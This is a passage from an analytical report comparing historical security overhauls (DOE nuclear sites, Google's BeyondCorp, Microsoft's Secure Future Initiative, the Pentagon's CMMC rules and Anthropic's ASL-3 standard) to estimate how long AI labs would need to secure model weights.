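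Replacing the obsolete threat standard took 21 months. The department was waiting for an intelligence assessment that was due in April 2002 but arrived in January 2003. Meanwhile, it circulated successive drafts for comment, under rules that allowed about 60 days for review and another 60 to settle disagreements. Officials argued about how many attackers to expect and what the sites could afford. Some told GAO that the result was a "funding basis threat", set by the budget. Government Executive's *Nuclear research sites not prepared for terrorism, report says* (2004) reports that the NNSA administrator denied that budgets had played a part.

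The new standard, issued in May 2003, assumed more attackers than the old one but, at most sites, fewer than the intelligence agencies expected. The department gave sites until the end of September 2006 to meet it. Most sites estimated that they would need two to five years, given adequate funding, so the slowest would finish in 2008. More detailed instructions, due in October 2003, came out three months late. The 2003 and 2004 budgets included no money to carry out the standard, and GAO thought the deadline unrealistic for some sites.

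In October 2004 the department raised the standard again and set a new deadline of October 2008. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) reported that it was uncertain whether the five sites it studied would meet that deadline. According to Lobsenz, a journalist writing for Defense Daily, a 2005 revision cut the assumed number of attackers by 25% everywhere except at Pantex and in the service that transports warheads. His source for the cut was the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigned for stronger protection.

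Some sites were not expected to meet even the lower standard on time. The Tech's *World and Nation* (2007) reported that the department told Congress in 2006 that six sites would meet the 2008 deadline, and that GAO doubted one of them would. *U.S. Energy Department lags in meeting deadlines for securing nuclear sites* (2007) names five more that would finish later, including Los Alamos and Y-12, though the department said that all sites by then met the 2003 version. In August 2008, two months before the deadline, the department replaced the design basis threat with a new policy. POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008), citing unnamed sources, reports that the new policy reduced the requirements at some sites.

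| Reform | Ordered | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterintelligence overhaul | February 1998 | Report to the White House within 120 days | Plan sent in November 1998 and issued to laboratories in March 1999 |
| Polygraph screening | After the February 1998 directive | No public date | First tests in March 1999, formal rule in December 1999, narrower programme in 2006 |
| New weapons agency (NNSA) | October 1999 | March 2000 | Opened in March 2000 |
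| Defences against the 2003 threat standard | May 2003 | September 2006 | In place at all sites by October 2007, according to the department |
| Defences against the 2004 standard, lowered in 2005 | October 2004 | October 2008 | At least five sites expected to be late, and the department replaced the standard in August 2008 |

The only reform in the table that clearly finished on time was the reorganization of offices. With the two threat standards, the department changed the requirement while sites were still working towards it, so nobody could say how late the original project was. To know whether it is on schedule, an AI lab should record the first version of its target and report against that version, even if it later has good reasons to change the target.

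### The uranium building and the break-in at Y-12

Rudman's panel had pointed out that much of the country's sensitive nuclear material was stored in buildings 12 to 50 years old that were not designed for long-term storage. To address this, Y-12 built the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, a fortified building for most of the nation's weapons-grade uranium. Construction began in 2004 on land the government already owned and guarded, and the building opened about six years later, in January 2010, at a cost of about $549 million. The department had recorded the problem with its old buildings in 1997, 13 years before the new one opened.

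On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences around the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached its outer wall. Guards heard them hammering on the wall but assumed the noise came from maintenance workers, according to Oak Ridge Today, a local news site. A critical camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. False alarms were so routine that guards ignored the real ones, according to POGO's *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*. A single guard arrived after about 20 minutes.

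The Department of Energy inspector general's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) attributes the breach to ineptitude in responding to alarms, failure to maintain critical equipment, and too much reliance on compensatory measures, which are temporary substitutes such as extra patrols in place of a broken camera. Managers had known about a large backlog of faulty equipment before the break-in. Inspectors came a month after the break-in to test the guards' knowledge, but someone had already leaked the questions and answers, as the inspector general confirmed in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

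The activists never got inside, and the walls may well have delayed a better-equipped group long enough for guards to respond. But the department had built the strongest storage building it knew how to, then let the cameras around it fail within three years. A lab that finishes its SL5 measures early, as the task force's idea of SL5 optionality requires, will have to pay people to maintain and test them for months or years before they are needed.

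### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

The weapons sites had large advantages over a private company. The NNSA and the department's clean-up office expected to spend nearly $900 million on physical security in 2004. The sites' scientists already held clearances, their guards carried automatic weapons, and the president could give the sites orders. Reform was slow despite these advantages, so it might be slower at AI labs.

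But several causes of the delay were specific to the department. It ran more than 50 major installations, many of them old. Its leaders changed every two or three years, and officials set its security budgets long in advance. An AI company has far fewer sites, newer buildings and a chief executive who can approve a purchase the same day. The 13 months that Clinton's order took to reach the laboratories is therefore a poor forecast for a company, where the same step might take weeks.

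The sites' estimate of two to five years for meeting the 2003 standard is more useful. It covered assessing weaknesses, training guards, closing old facilities and moving material while the sites kept working, which resembles what an AI lab would have to do. It also matches experts' range for SL5, and it came from people with no stake in AI policy. The match may be partly coincidence, because the two projects differ and the weapons sites started with much stronger security than any AI lab has now.

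AI labs may also find it harder to overcome staff resistance to security rules. A weapons designer who disliked the new rules had few other places to do the same work, but an AI researcher can often join a competitor within weeks. That gives AI staff more power to refuse intrusive measures such as polygraphs or a ban on personal devices, especially if rival labs don't impose them. The panel's findings suggest that a lab should introduce unpopular rules early and apply them to everyone, including its leaders, because people at the weapons sites had good reason to think any new rule would soon go away.

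## Security overhauls at Google after 2010 and Microsoft after 2023

Google and Microsoft each rebuilt their internal security after a state-backed intrusion. Neither faced the clearance queues and congressional budgets that delayed the weapons sites, but the largest changes still took years. Google took about four years to move most of its internal applications to a new access system. Microsoft announced its overhaul in November 2023, and by July 2026 it had met its targets for three of the 28 objectives it had counted in 2025. The changes that took less than a year mostly affected a few central systems or removed things nobody was using.

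### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered that attackers had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property, and in January 2010 it disclosed the intrusion and said it came from China. The attackers had also tried to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and the same campaign hit at least 20 other large companies. The security firm McAfee named it Operation Aurora.

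The New York Times reported that the attackers first sent an instant message to a Google employee in China. A link in the message led to a malicious website, which gave the attackers control of the employee's computer. They then reached the computers of software developers at headquarters and, after that, a store of source code that included the program that managed users' passwords.

Like most companies at the time, Google protected its internal systems with a firewall. Staff outside the office connected through a VPN, an encrypted link that makes a distant computer part of the office network. Google gave computers inside the firewall a good deal of trust, so an attacker who took over one could more easily break into the others.

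### Access by user and device

In about 2011, Google began to replace this arrangement with a project called BeyondCorp, which its engineers described in a series of articles from 2014 onwards. Access now depends on who the user is and which device they have, and sitting in a Google office gives no extra privileges. The system has four main parts:

1. **Device inventory:** Google keeps a record of every laptop and phone it manages, including whether the software is up to date, and gives each one a digital certificate that identifies it.
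2. **Staff directory:** A list linked to personnel records holds each person's job and groups, so someone who changes jobs also changes access.
3. **Access proxy:** Internal applications sit behind a gateway on the public internet, which encrypts the connection and makes the user log in.
4. **Access control engine:** For each request, this software compares the user and the device with the application's rules.

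An accountant might therefore be able to open the company's accounts on an up-to-date work laptop in a café but not on an old phone at their desk. In the office, the laptop joins a network that provides little more than an internet connection.

BeyondCorp would not have prevented the first step of Aurora, because an attacker who controls an employee's computer can still act as that employee. It should make the later steps harder, because the attacker can reach only what that employee is allowed to use from that computer.

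### Moving staff without stopping their work

Google moved each application to the proxy in stages. At first, staff connected to it directly from the office and through the VPN elsewhere. Google then put the application behind the proxy for people outside the office, while those inside still connected directly. Finally, everyone used the proxy. The web address stayed the same throughout, so most staff had little to relearn. Google also restricted the VPN to people who could show they needed it and withdrew it from those who had stopped using it.

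The riskiest step was moving people's computers off the trusted office network, because any forgotten application would stop working. Google therefore installed software on staff computers that simulated the new network. At first, the software only recorded which connections the new network would have blocked, and engineers used the records to find and fix the remaining applications. Once nearly all of a person's traffic would have got through, Google could switch the software to blocking the rest, and move the computer to the new network if nothing important broke.

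Some tools did not use web connections, so engineers had to build special routes for them. The device inventory was also difficult to build because Google combined more than 15 data sources, which often identified the same laptop differently, for example by serial number in one and network address in another. Until someone matched these records, the system could not determine whether the laptop should have access. Google also grew from about 24,000 employees at the end of 2010 to more than 60,000 five years later.

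In 2015, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had moved about 90% of its corporate applications to the new system. Google's engineers were still publishing articles on the migration in 2017, so moving the rest evidently took some time.

### Hardware login keys and verified code

BeyondCorp relies on knowing who the user is, so stolen passwords are a serious weakness. One-time codes, sent by text or generated by an app, help only partly, because an attacker can collect the code through a fake login page and use it at once. A hardware login key is a small device that signs a message containing the website's address, so a signature made for a fake site doesn't work on the real one.

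Google was piloting security keys by January 2013 and began requiring them for all employees in early 2017. Its researchers reported in 2016 that staff logged in faster with the keys than with one-time codes and needed less help from the support desk. In 2018, Google, which had more than 85,000 employees, told the security journalist Brian Krebs that it had had no confirmed account takeovers since introducing the keys. The result is impressive, but it covers only one kind of attack and is self-reported.

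Another system, Binary Authorization for Borg, controls which programs may run in Google's data centres (Borg is the software that assigns programs to machines). Before a program starts, the system checks for evidence that a second engineer reviewed the source code and that Google's official build system produced the program from that code. This makes it hard for an intruder or a dishonest employee to run altered code without help. Teams could start with a setting that only reported violations and turn on blocking later, much as BeyondCorp did with its simulator. Emergency overrides are possible but leave a record for others to examine.

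| Google's change | Early step | Later milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by user and device | Project began in about 2011 | About 90% of corporate applications moved by 2015 | About four years |
| Hardware login keys | Pilot under way by January 2013 | Required for all employees from early 2017 | About four years |
| Verified code | In use by about 2013 | Mandatory for all production programs by 2021 | Up to eight years |

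The last figure is an upper limit, because Google did not say when in those eight years the rule became mandatory. Google ran the three projects partly in parallel and still needed most of a decade. The projects probably help Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, meet its commitments on model weights, whereas a younger lab has to build equivalents from scratch.

### The stolen signing key

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the login system issues a token, a short piece of data that confirms the person's identity. It signs the token with a secret key, and other services accept any token with a valid signature. Someone who steals the key can therefore forge tokens and pose as other users without knowing their passwords.

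The Chinese group Storm-0558 obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, tokens signed with it also opened the mailboxes of companies and governments. In May 2023, the group used the key to break into the accounts of senior US and UK officials, as Uren (2024) recounts from the official review. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Accused of 'Cascade of Errors' in 2023 Chinese Outlook Attack* (2024) reports that the attack reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group had access for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

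Nobody has publicly established how the group got the key. Microsoft first suggested that the key had accidentally ended up in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, Microsoft later disclosed that it didn't have enough evidence for this. Microsoft could make any remaining copy useless by replacing the key, but a lab has no similar way to disable stolen weights.

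The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government set up in 2021, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in April 2024. The executive summary, excerpted in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024), calls the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The Board also criticised Microsoft for having no automatic way to replace the keys for consumer accounts. Staff had replaced them by hand until 2021, then put off this small task for two years because it had contributed to an outage.

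### The email intrusion of 2024

Microsoft announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, on 2 November 2023. Later that month, a Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old test account that had no multifactor authentication. The group then used the account to reach the email of some of Microsoft's top executives. Microsoft discovered the intrusion in January 2024, and the group later obtained some source code, according to Neowin's *Microsoft officially says it is "making security our top priority"*.

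Microsoft sold multifactor authentication, which could have prevented this, but it had lost track of one account. On 3 May 2024, it expanded the initiative and made security its top priority, ahead of new features (*Security above all else*, 2024).

The Secure Future Initiative (SFI) was Microsoft's second overhaul of this kind. Bill Gates launched the first, Trustworthy Computing, in 2002, and the company halted development of its core software during that effort, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*. Thurrott disputes Microsoft's claim that SFI is the largest cybersecurity project in history, because it did not include a similar halt.

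### How the Secure Future Initiative works

The initiative has six pillars, which cover identities and secrets, tenants, networks, engineering systems, threat detection, and threat response. A tenant is an organisation's separate area within Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft itself owns a very large number of them. Each pillar contains standards, such as "use login methods that resist phishing".

Microsoft aims for 100% adoption of every standard, according to its *September 2024 progress report* (2024), but it admits that many will never reach 100% because the amount of work changes along the way. For each standard, the company uses templates to give new projects the right settings from the start, automatic checks to stop existing projects from falling out of compliance, and an inventory to find old systems that still need repair.

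By April 2025, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months into its security overhaul, or about 31,000 person-years. The company has more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers, so this was like taking about a third of them off other work for most of a year.

### Progress against the targets

The table's four columns give progress figures from successive rounds of reporting. The first column comes from the September 2024 report. The second comes from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), published in April, except for the figure on secrets, which comes from Microsoft's online status page. The third comes from the November edition, also called *Securing our future* (2025), and from the same status page. The fourth comes from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July. The target in each row is 100%, by Microsoft's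 general rule. A dash means that these sources give no comparable figure.

| Measure | Sept 2024 | April 2025 | Nov 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff logins that resist phishing | Done for production systems, under way elsewhere | 92% | 99.6% | 99.97% |
| Microsoft Entra login tokens checked by standard software | 73% | 90% | 94% | – |
| Secrets confined to one part of the company's systems | – | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |
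| Cloud resources moved off an old management system | – | 88% | 98% | – |
| Production infrastructure in a central inventory | – | 97% | 98% | – |
| Programme to reduce applications with excessive access | – | – | 78% | – |
| Services that keep security logs in the standard format | – | – | 72% | – |
| Microsoft's own internet addresses labelled for network control | – | – | 21% | – |

The last few percentage points can matter more than the earlier ones because one weak account can be enough for an attacker, as it was for the Russian group. Suppose Microsoft had 200,000 combinations of user and device. At 99.6% coverage, 800 of them would lack the stronger login, compared with 60 at 99.97%.

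The number of well-advanced objectives has grown slowly. In April 2025, five of the 28 were nearing completion and 11 had made "significant progress", meaning they were at least 66% done, according to CSO's *Microsoft SFI update*. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists five nearing completion and 12 with significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three at their target, three nearing completion and 12 with significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, the number at least two-thirds done rose from 16 to 18 in 15 months, leaving ten below that level. These counts don't show progress within each category, but they suggest that Microsoft will need several more years.

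### Which parts were fast

Microsoft fixed the weakness behind the 2023 theft in about ten months. By September 2024, it had moved the keys that sign login tokens into tamper-resistant hardware, for both its public and US government clouds, and had automated their replacement so that no person handles them. It then spent longer adding another layer of protection by moving the software that uses the keys onto machines with confidential computing. The consumer login service had moved by April 2025, and about 95% of the machines for the corporate service, Entra ID, had moved by that November.

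Microsoft also quickly removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants in the same ten months. It removed only about 1.1 million more tenants over the next 14 months, but the total number of applications removed had almost doubled to 1.4 million by July 2026. Unused accounts and programs therefore need regular clearing. Microsoft issued 15,000 locked-down computers for sensitive work in three months and shortened the life of one type of developer access credential to seven days.

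The slow work required thousands of teams to change their own software. A central team can't simply switch every service to a new log format or cut an application's access, because it doesn't know what would stop working. Some of the work depends on an inventory, since nobody can label or repair a system that isn't listed. Microsoft had more than 99% of its network equipment in a central inventory by September 2024, but 14 months later it had labelled only 21% of its own internet addresses.

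An AI lab's weight storage is more like Microsoft's signing keys than the company's whole software estate, because it consists of a few important systems that one team can control. Ten months is therefore a plausible estimate for hardening it, if the lab knows where all the copies of the weights are. Restricting what every researcher's tools can do looks more like the slow work of securing the whole estate, although a lab only a few years old has fewer forgotten systems to find.

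### Pay, reviews and habits

Microsoft used pay and promotion to make managers care about security. In May 2024, it tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security performance, and from that July it made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review. Senior leaders reviewed progress weekly, and the board received quarterly reports. Each engineering division got a deputy security chief responsible for its risks. According to CPO Magazine, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to put security ahead of releasing new features or supporting old systems.

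These management changes took only months, but their effect on people's habits is harder to judge. By April 2025, 99% of employees had completed the basic security courses, which shows attendance and little else. A better sign is that engineers' attitudes to security improved by nine points between February 2024 and November 2025 by Microsoft's own measure, though Microsoft does not say what scale it used.

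Microsoft wrote in its September 2024 report that developers tend to find ways around security rules that make their work harder, so it tries to design each standard to save them time as well. Google had reached the same conclusion separately, and its login keys were both safer and faster. An AI lab can't count on top-tier security to save time, because an isolated network with no interactive access to the weights will slow researchers down however well the lab designs it.

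A change of leadership can also weaken a reform, as it did repeatedly at the Department of Energy. Hayete Gallot replaced Charlie Bell as leader of Microsoft's initiative in February 2026, when Bell moved to a non-management role, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Unveils Cost-Saving AI Cybersecurity Model*. The July 2026 report came out after this change, so the programme has at least continued under Gallot.

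### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Nearly all these figures come from the companies themselves. Outside experts cautiously welcomed Microsoft's first report, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*, and Practical 365's *Practical Protection* notes that it's hard to tell from the outside whether the initiative works. The Review Board might have checked, but the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

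The measures also change. Microsoft's login figure covered accounts in April 2025 and combinations of user and device by July 2026. In November 2025, Microsoft described a project to block development systems from unvetted public software sources as about 89% complete. In July 2026, it said that 83% of those systems could not reach unapproved sources. The two figures may measure different things, so a reader can't tell whether the work advanced or regressed. Of the Board's 17 recommendations that applied to Microsoft, the September 2024 report listed only two as complete, 13 as in progress and two as matters on which Microsoft was eager to collaborate.

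The Board had asked Microsoft to publish a plan with specific timelines, but the company's progress pages give percentages and hardly any deadlines, apart from a goal of moving critical products to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029. Without original deadlines, it is possible to calculate how long the programme has taken so far but not how late it is.

Both companies also acted after a humiliating breach, which gave their leaders a reason to accept the expense and disruption. A lab trying to prevent its first serious theft would need another reason, and might move more slowly. It would also have less to fix, which could speed it up. Two cases are too few to show which effect is larger.

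Neither company claims it can stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Google's record on phishing also does not show how well it guards against theft by its own employees. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets about its AI systems. They alleged that he had copied information into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account. BeyondCorp checks that the user and the device are genuine, and Ding was a real employee using his work laptop.

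SL5 also requires a different kind of network. BeyondCorp makes internal applications reachable from anywhere on the internet, provided the user and device pass the checks. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues keeps those checks but also requires staff to be inside a shielded room to reach the weights' network. A lab that had copied everything Google did would have the good device list and reliable logins that SL5 needs, but it would still have to get the shielded facility built.

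## Cybersecurity rules for US defence contractors: the record of a mandate

The US Department of Defense ordered its suppliers, by contract, to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017, whereas Google and Microsoft chose to rebuild their security after an intrusion. By August 2026, about 2,000 of the roughly 80,000 firms that would need an independent certificate of compliance had one. In July 2026, the department had suspended the rule that would have made the certificates compulsory. Much of the delay came from writing rules and training assessors, so the case is a better guide to how long a government mandate takes than to how long an AI developer needs to install a protection.

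### The 2017 deadline

The department buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them hold sensitive but unclassified material, such as technical drawings and specifications, which the government calls controlled unclassified information (CUI). Since 2016, the department has required firms that handle CUI to follow a NIST document, SP 800-171. Its 110 requirements are mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication, limits on each user's access, activity logs and prompt software updates.

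Firms had until 31 December 2017 to comply. The department let them meet that date with a written security plan and a list of the gaps they still had to close, and it did not routinely check the result. In 2019, its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently implementing the requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits assessors for the department, also says that contractors were misreporting their compliance. It had to meet the same 110 requirements itself, and admits that its self-assessment was less rigorous than the practice assessment it later paid for and the official one that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since IT staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own failure. The Cyber AB has a stake in outside assessment, but its account of its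 own shortcomings is still useful evidence.

### Six years to write the rules

In December 2019, Congress passed a law telling the Department of Defense to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for its suppliers. The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which added few new controls for most firms but required proof that they had the existing ones. The department published an interim rule that September, and it took effect two months later.

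Firms objected that the scheme was complicated and that outside assessments cost too much. About three quarters of the department's suppliers are small businesses. In November 2021, the department announced a simpler version with three levels instead of five.

The new version then had to go through federal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final text. The rule establishing the programme appeared in October 2024, after a process that McGuireWoods' *DoD Issues Final CMMC Framework for Defense Contractors* (2024) describes as nearly five years long. The department needed a second rule to put the requirements into contracts. DefenseScoop's *DOD releases final rule for CMMC* (2024) reported that the department planned to start doing so by mid-2025, but the second rule did not take effect until 10 November 2025.

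| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who assesses the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a government contract | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the CUI is defence-related, otherwise the firm itself |
| 3 | CUI linked to critical programmes or assets | The same 110, plus 24 aimed at sophisticated attackers | A Defense Department assessment centre, every three years |

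Firms at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. The department planned to introduce the scheme in four annual phases. Phase 1 required self-assessments from November 2025. Phase 2 would have added outside assessments at Level 2 from November 2026, and Phase 3 would have added government assessments at Level 3 from November 2027. Phase 4 would have applied the scheme in full to all applicable contracts from November 2028.

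### The suspension of Phase 2

The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, before it began, and ordered a 60-day review. It argued that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. Officials also cited a shortage of assessors, SecurityWeek reported.

GAO had warned about that shortage in March. The department relied on private firms to train enough assessors but had not documented what it would do if they fell short. Officials told GAO that they had not assessed such risks because the risks were outside the department's control, and that the department could waive assessments if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the underlying problem and, if frequent, could defeat the programme's purpose.

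Lawyers disagreed about how far the suspension went. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026) wrote in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* that officials could still demand an outside assessment for a particular contract, while National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* said they could not. In September, a further memo told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments. The 110 requirements and the self-assessments stayed in force.

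SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the review drew more than 1,100 responses and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. Phase 2 was still on hold on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* quotes one who said the department's task force had found that clearer marking of CUI would do the most to reduce the number of firms facing these costs. At present, firms may secure a whole package of data because nobody has told them which part is sensitive.

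Most firms that had started seem to have continued. According to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, most respondents to a survey by Redspin, a company that carries out the assessments, were still working towards Level 2 or already had it. The survey also found that cybersecurity spending was largely unchanged. Firms that answer an assessor's survey are probably more committed than the rest.

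### Certified firms and available assessors

ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, puts the number of contractors that would need a Level 2 certificate at about 80,000. Others use 100,000. In the table, the December figures come from GAO and the August figures from The Cyber AB. The May figures come from *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026), which quotes one executive's estimate that 1% of 100,000 firms had the certificate.

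| | December 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms authorised to assess others | 92 | 103 | Over 110 |
| Certified individual assessors | 633 | – | Over 1,100 |
| Contractors with a Level 2 certificate | – | Roughly 1,000 | About 2,000 |

On these figures, about 2.5% of the firms that would need a certificate had one in August. The share that meets the requirements is probably higher, because assessors issued the first certificates only in early 2025 and most contracts did not yet demand one. Nobody has counted the firms that comply without a certificate.

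The assessors could not have kept up with full demand. If 80,000 firms each need an assessment every three years, assessors must complete about 26,700 a year. Each assessment requires at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 assessors make up about 367 teams. Each team would have to complete about 73 assessments a year, each covering 320 objectives. The Cyber AB nevertheless expected there to be enough capacity by the end of 2028, when the original rollout was due to finish.

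New assessors also have to wait for a background investigation by DCSA. The Cyber AB says these investigations take several months and have created a bottleneck, and it wants to allow commercial checks instead. *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting* reports that contractors were already booking assessments months ahead, and describes gaps in how the programme had authorised assessment firms. Authorising more firms faster could make those gaps worse.

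### The cost to small firms

Fuentes and colleagues report that the department estimates an outside assessment costs about $105,000. Closing the security gaps beforehand costs a small business about $148,200 in the first year and a larger one about $543,400. The head of a five-person company told the House subcommittee that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for the preparation, the assessment and any fixes, or almost $40,000 per employee.

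The Cyber AB disputes that small firms can't meet the requirements, pointing out that about 80% of the authorised assessment firms are small businesses that have met the same 110. However, these firms sell cybersecurity services, so unlike a machine shop, they start with the necessary skills and can hope to earn the money back from customers.

### Enforcement through the False Claims Act

With outside assessments suspended, the government depends largely on punishing firms that misreport their security. Under the False Claims Act, a company that makes a false claim to the government, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, can owe three times the resulting loss, plus penalties. Whistleblowers, including employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Since launching its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in 2021, the Justice Department has used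 the law against contractors that exaggerate their security.

In 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle one such case. It had reported a score of 104 for its compliance with the NIST requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later put the true score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report. In another case, Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 over claims that it had failed to implement required controls and submitted a false score.

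The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment failed despite this threat. But the inspector general's findings date from 2019, two years before the initiative began, so they aren't evidence of how well the stronger enforcement works. The main weakness of enforcement as a way to protect secrets is that the penalty comes after the firm has been exposed, often for years.

The law also does little to enforce an AI lab's general security promises, which the lab makes to the public. A lab with a defence contract may have to meet the 110 requirements on the systems that hold CUI, but its model weights may be on other systems.

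### Which delays AI developers would share

SL5 won't necessarily take far longer than the nine years contractors took to adopt ordinary controls, even though it is much harder. The 110 requirements include no shielded rooms, tamper-resistant chips or physical caps on outgoing data, and they were never meant to stop a top-priority operation by a major state. But the contractor figures describe tens of thousands of firms, most of them small, while SL5 concerns a handful of developers that spend billions of dollars on computing. A better comparison would be with the best-funded contractors, though the certificate totals don't show how long they took.

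Cost would be little barrier for AI developers themselves, but it could still affect them through their suppliers. A Georgia manufacturer told the subcommittee that she might lose specialist subcontractors, such as heat-treatment firms, if they could not meet the security rules. An AI lab that imposes strict rules on small makers of cooling or power equipment could have the same problem, and should allow time to help them comply or to find replacements.

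Unclear marking would matter less for model weights than for research secrets. A lab can list the files that contain its weights, but it is much harder to mark every message or notebook that reveals a valuable training method.

AI labs would have almost the same problem with self-assessment. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets a lab's own security chief accredit its buildings, and that person would face the same pressure as the IT staff at The Cyber AB. Hiring outside testers early would help, though few people can imitate an OC5 attacker. If five developers each needed ten such testers for six months a year, they would need the equivalent of only 25 full-time testers, compared with more than 1,100 CMMC assessors. But the labs would be competing for those testers with intelligence agencies and each other.

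Rulemaking would delay a developer only if the developer waited for the government to act. Congress asked for a framework in December 2019, and the phased requirements first entered contracts in November 2025, almost six years later. If Congress ordered AI developers to reach SL5 in January 2027 and the process took as long, the first obligations would arrive in about December 2032, at least three years after the SL5 Task Force's target. An agency can move faster, as the department did with its interim rule in 2020, but the department announced a redesign 14 months later.

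Slow rulemaking can also keep an old standard in use. NIST revised SP 800-171 in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the previous version, and training materials could take up to a year to update after the department adopts the new one. NIST's draft for AI data centres could become outdated in the same way if it became a contract requirement.

Periodic certification suits AI labs especially badly. Under CMMC, a firm that makes a significant change to its certified network has to pay for another full assessment, and The Cyber AB says this discourages firms from improving their security. Frontier developers constantly add chips, buildings and software, so they would need continuous checks on the systems that hold their weights, with new assessments limited to the parts that have changed.

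## What AI developers have scheduled and what they have delivered

AI developers mostly write their own security rules and decide when they have met them, whereas the Defense Department wrote the rules for its contractors. Several developers have published the protections they promise at each capability threshold, usually without dates. Anthropic has gone furthest, having activated a security standard in May 2025 and begun publishing a list of dated goals in 2026. It met most of the goals that required only a report or a prototype. The goal closest to SL5, a trial of isolated networks, took four times as long as planned and largely left out physical security.

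### Anthropic's security standard of May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties capability thresholds to groups of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its deployment standard makes it harder for customers to misuse a model, and its security standard protects the weights.

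In October 2024, Anthropic listed 17 kinds of security control that it planned for ASL-3, and said that many of them were already in place. It activated the standard the following May. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new controls and describes four in some detail:

- Anthropic caps outgoing data, though it called this control preliminary and expected to tighten it over time.
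- An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically.
- Company devices run only approved software.
- Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and every change needs a digital signature.

Activation came seven months after the detailed plan and 20 months after the first policy. Neither figure shows exactly how long the upgrade took, because Anthropic had some of the controls before it published the plan and was still improving others after activation. Both are consistent with RAND's estimate of about a year for its urgent measures, several of which are on Anthropic's list.

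Outsiders can't compare the plan with the result item by item, because the 2025 account of the new measures isn't presented as complete. For example, it doesn't mention the regular sweeps for listening devices or the several internal clearance levels in the 2024 plan. Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5% to 10% of its employees, and at activation 5.2% worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles.

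Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed it. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below the ASL-3 threshold but had improved on tests related to biological weapons, so Anthropic began upgrading its protections before the next model was ready. It wanted them in place before they became necessary and expected to need practice with them. It then could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, partly because testing takes longer as models get closer to it.

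Upgrading security this early keeps exposure near zero. The upgrade was needed within nine months, since by February 2026 Anthropic considered ASL-3 a requirement for its best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

### The late change on insiders

Anthropic designed the security standard to stop activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted hacking by states. It doesn't cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, nor about ten other groups with similar resources.

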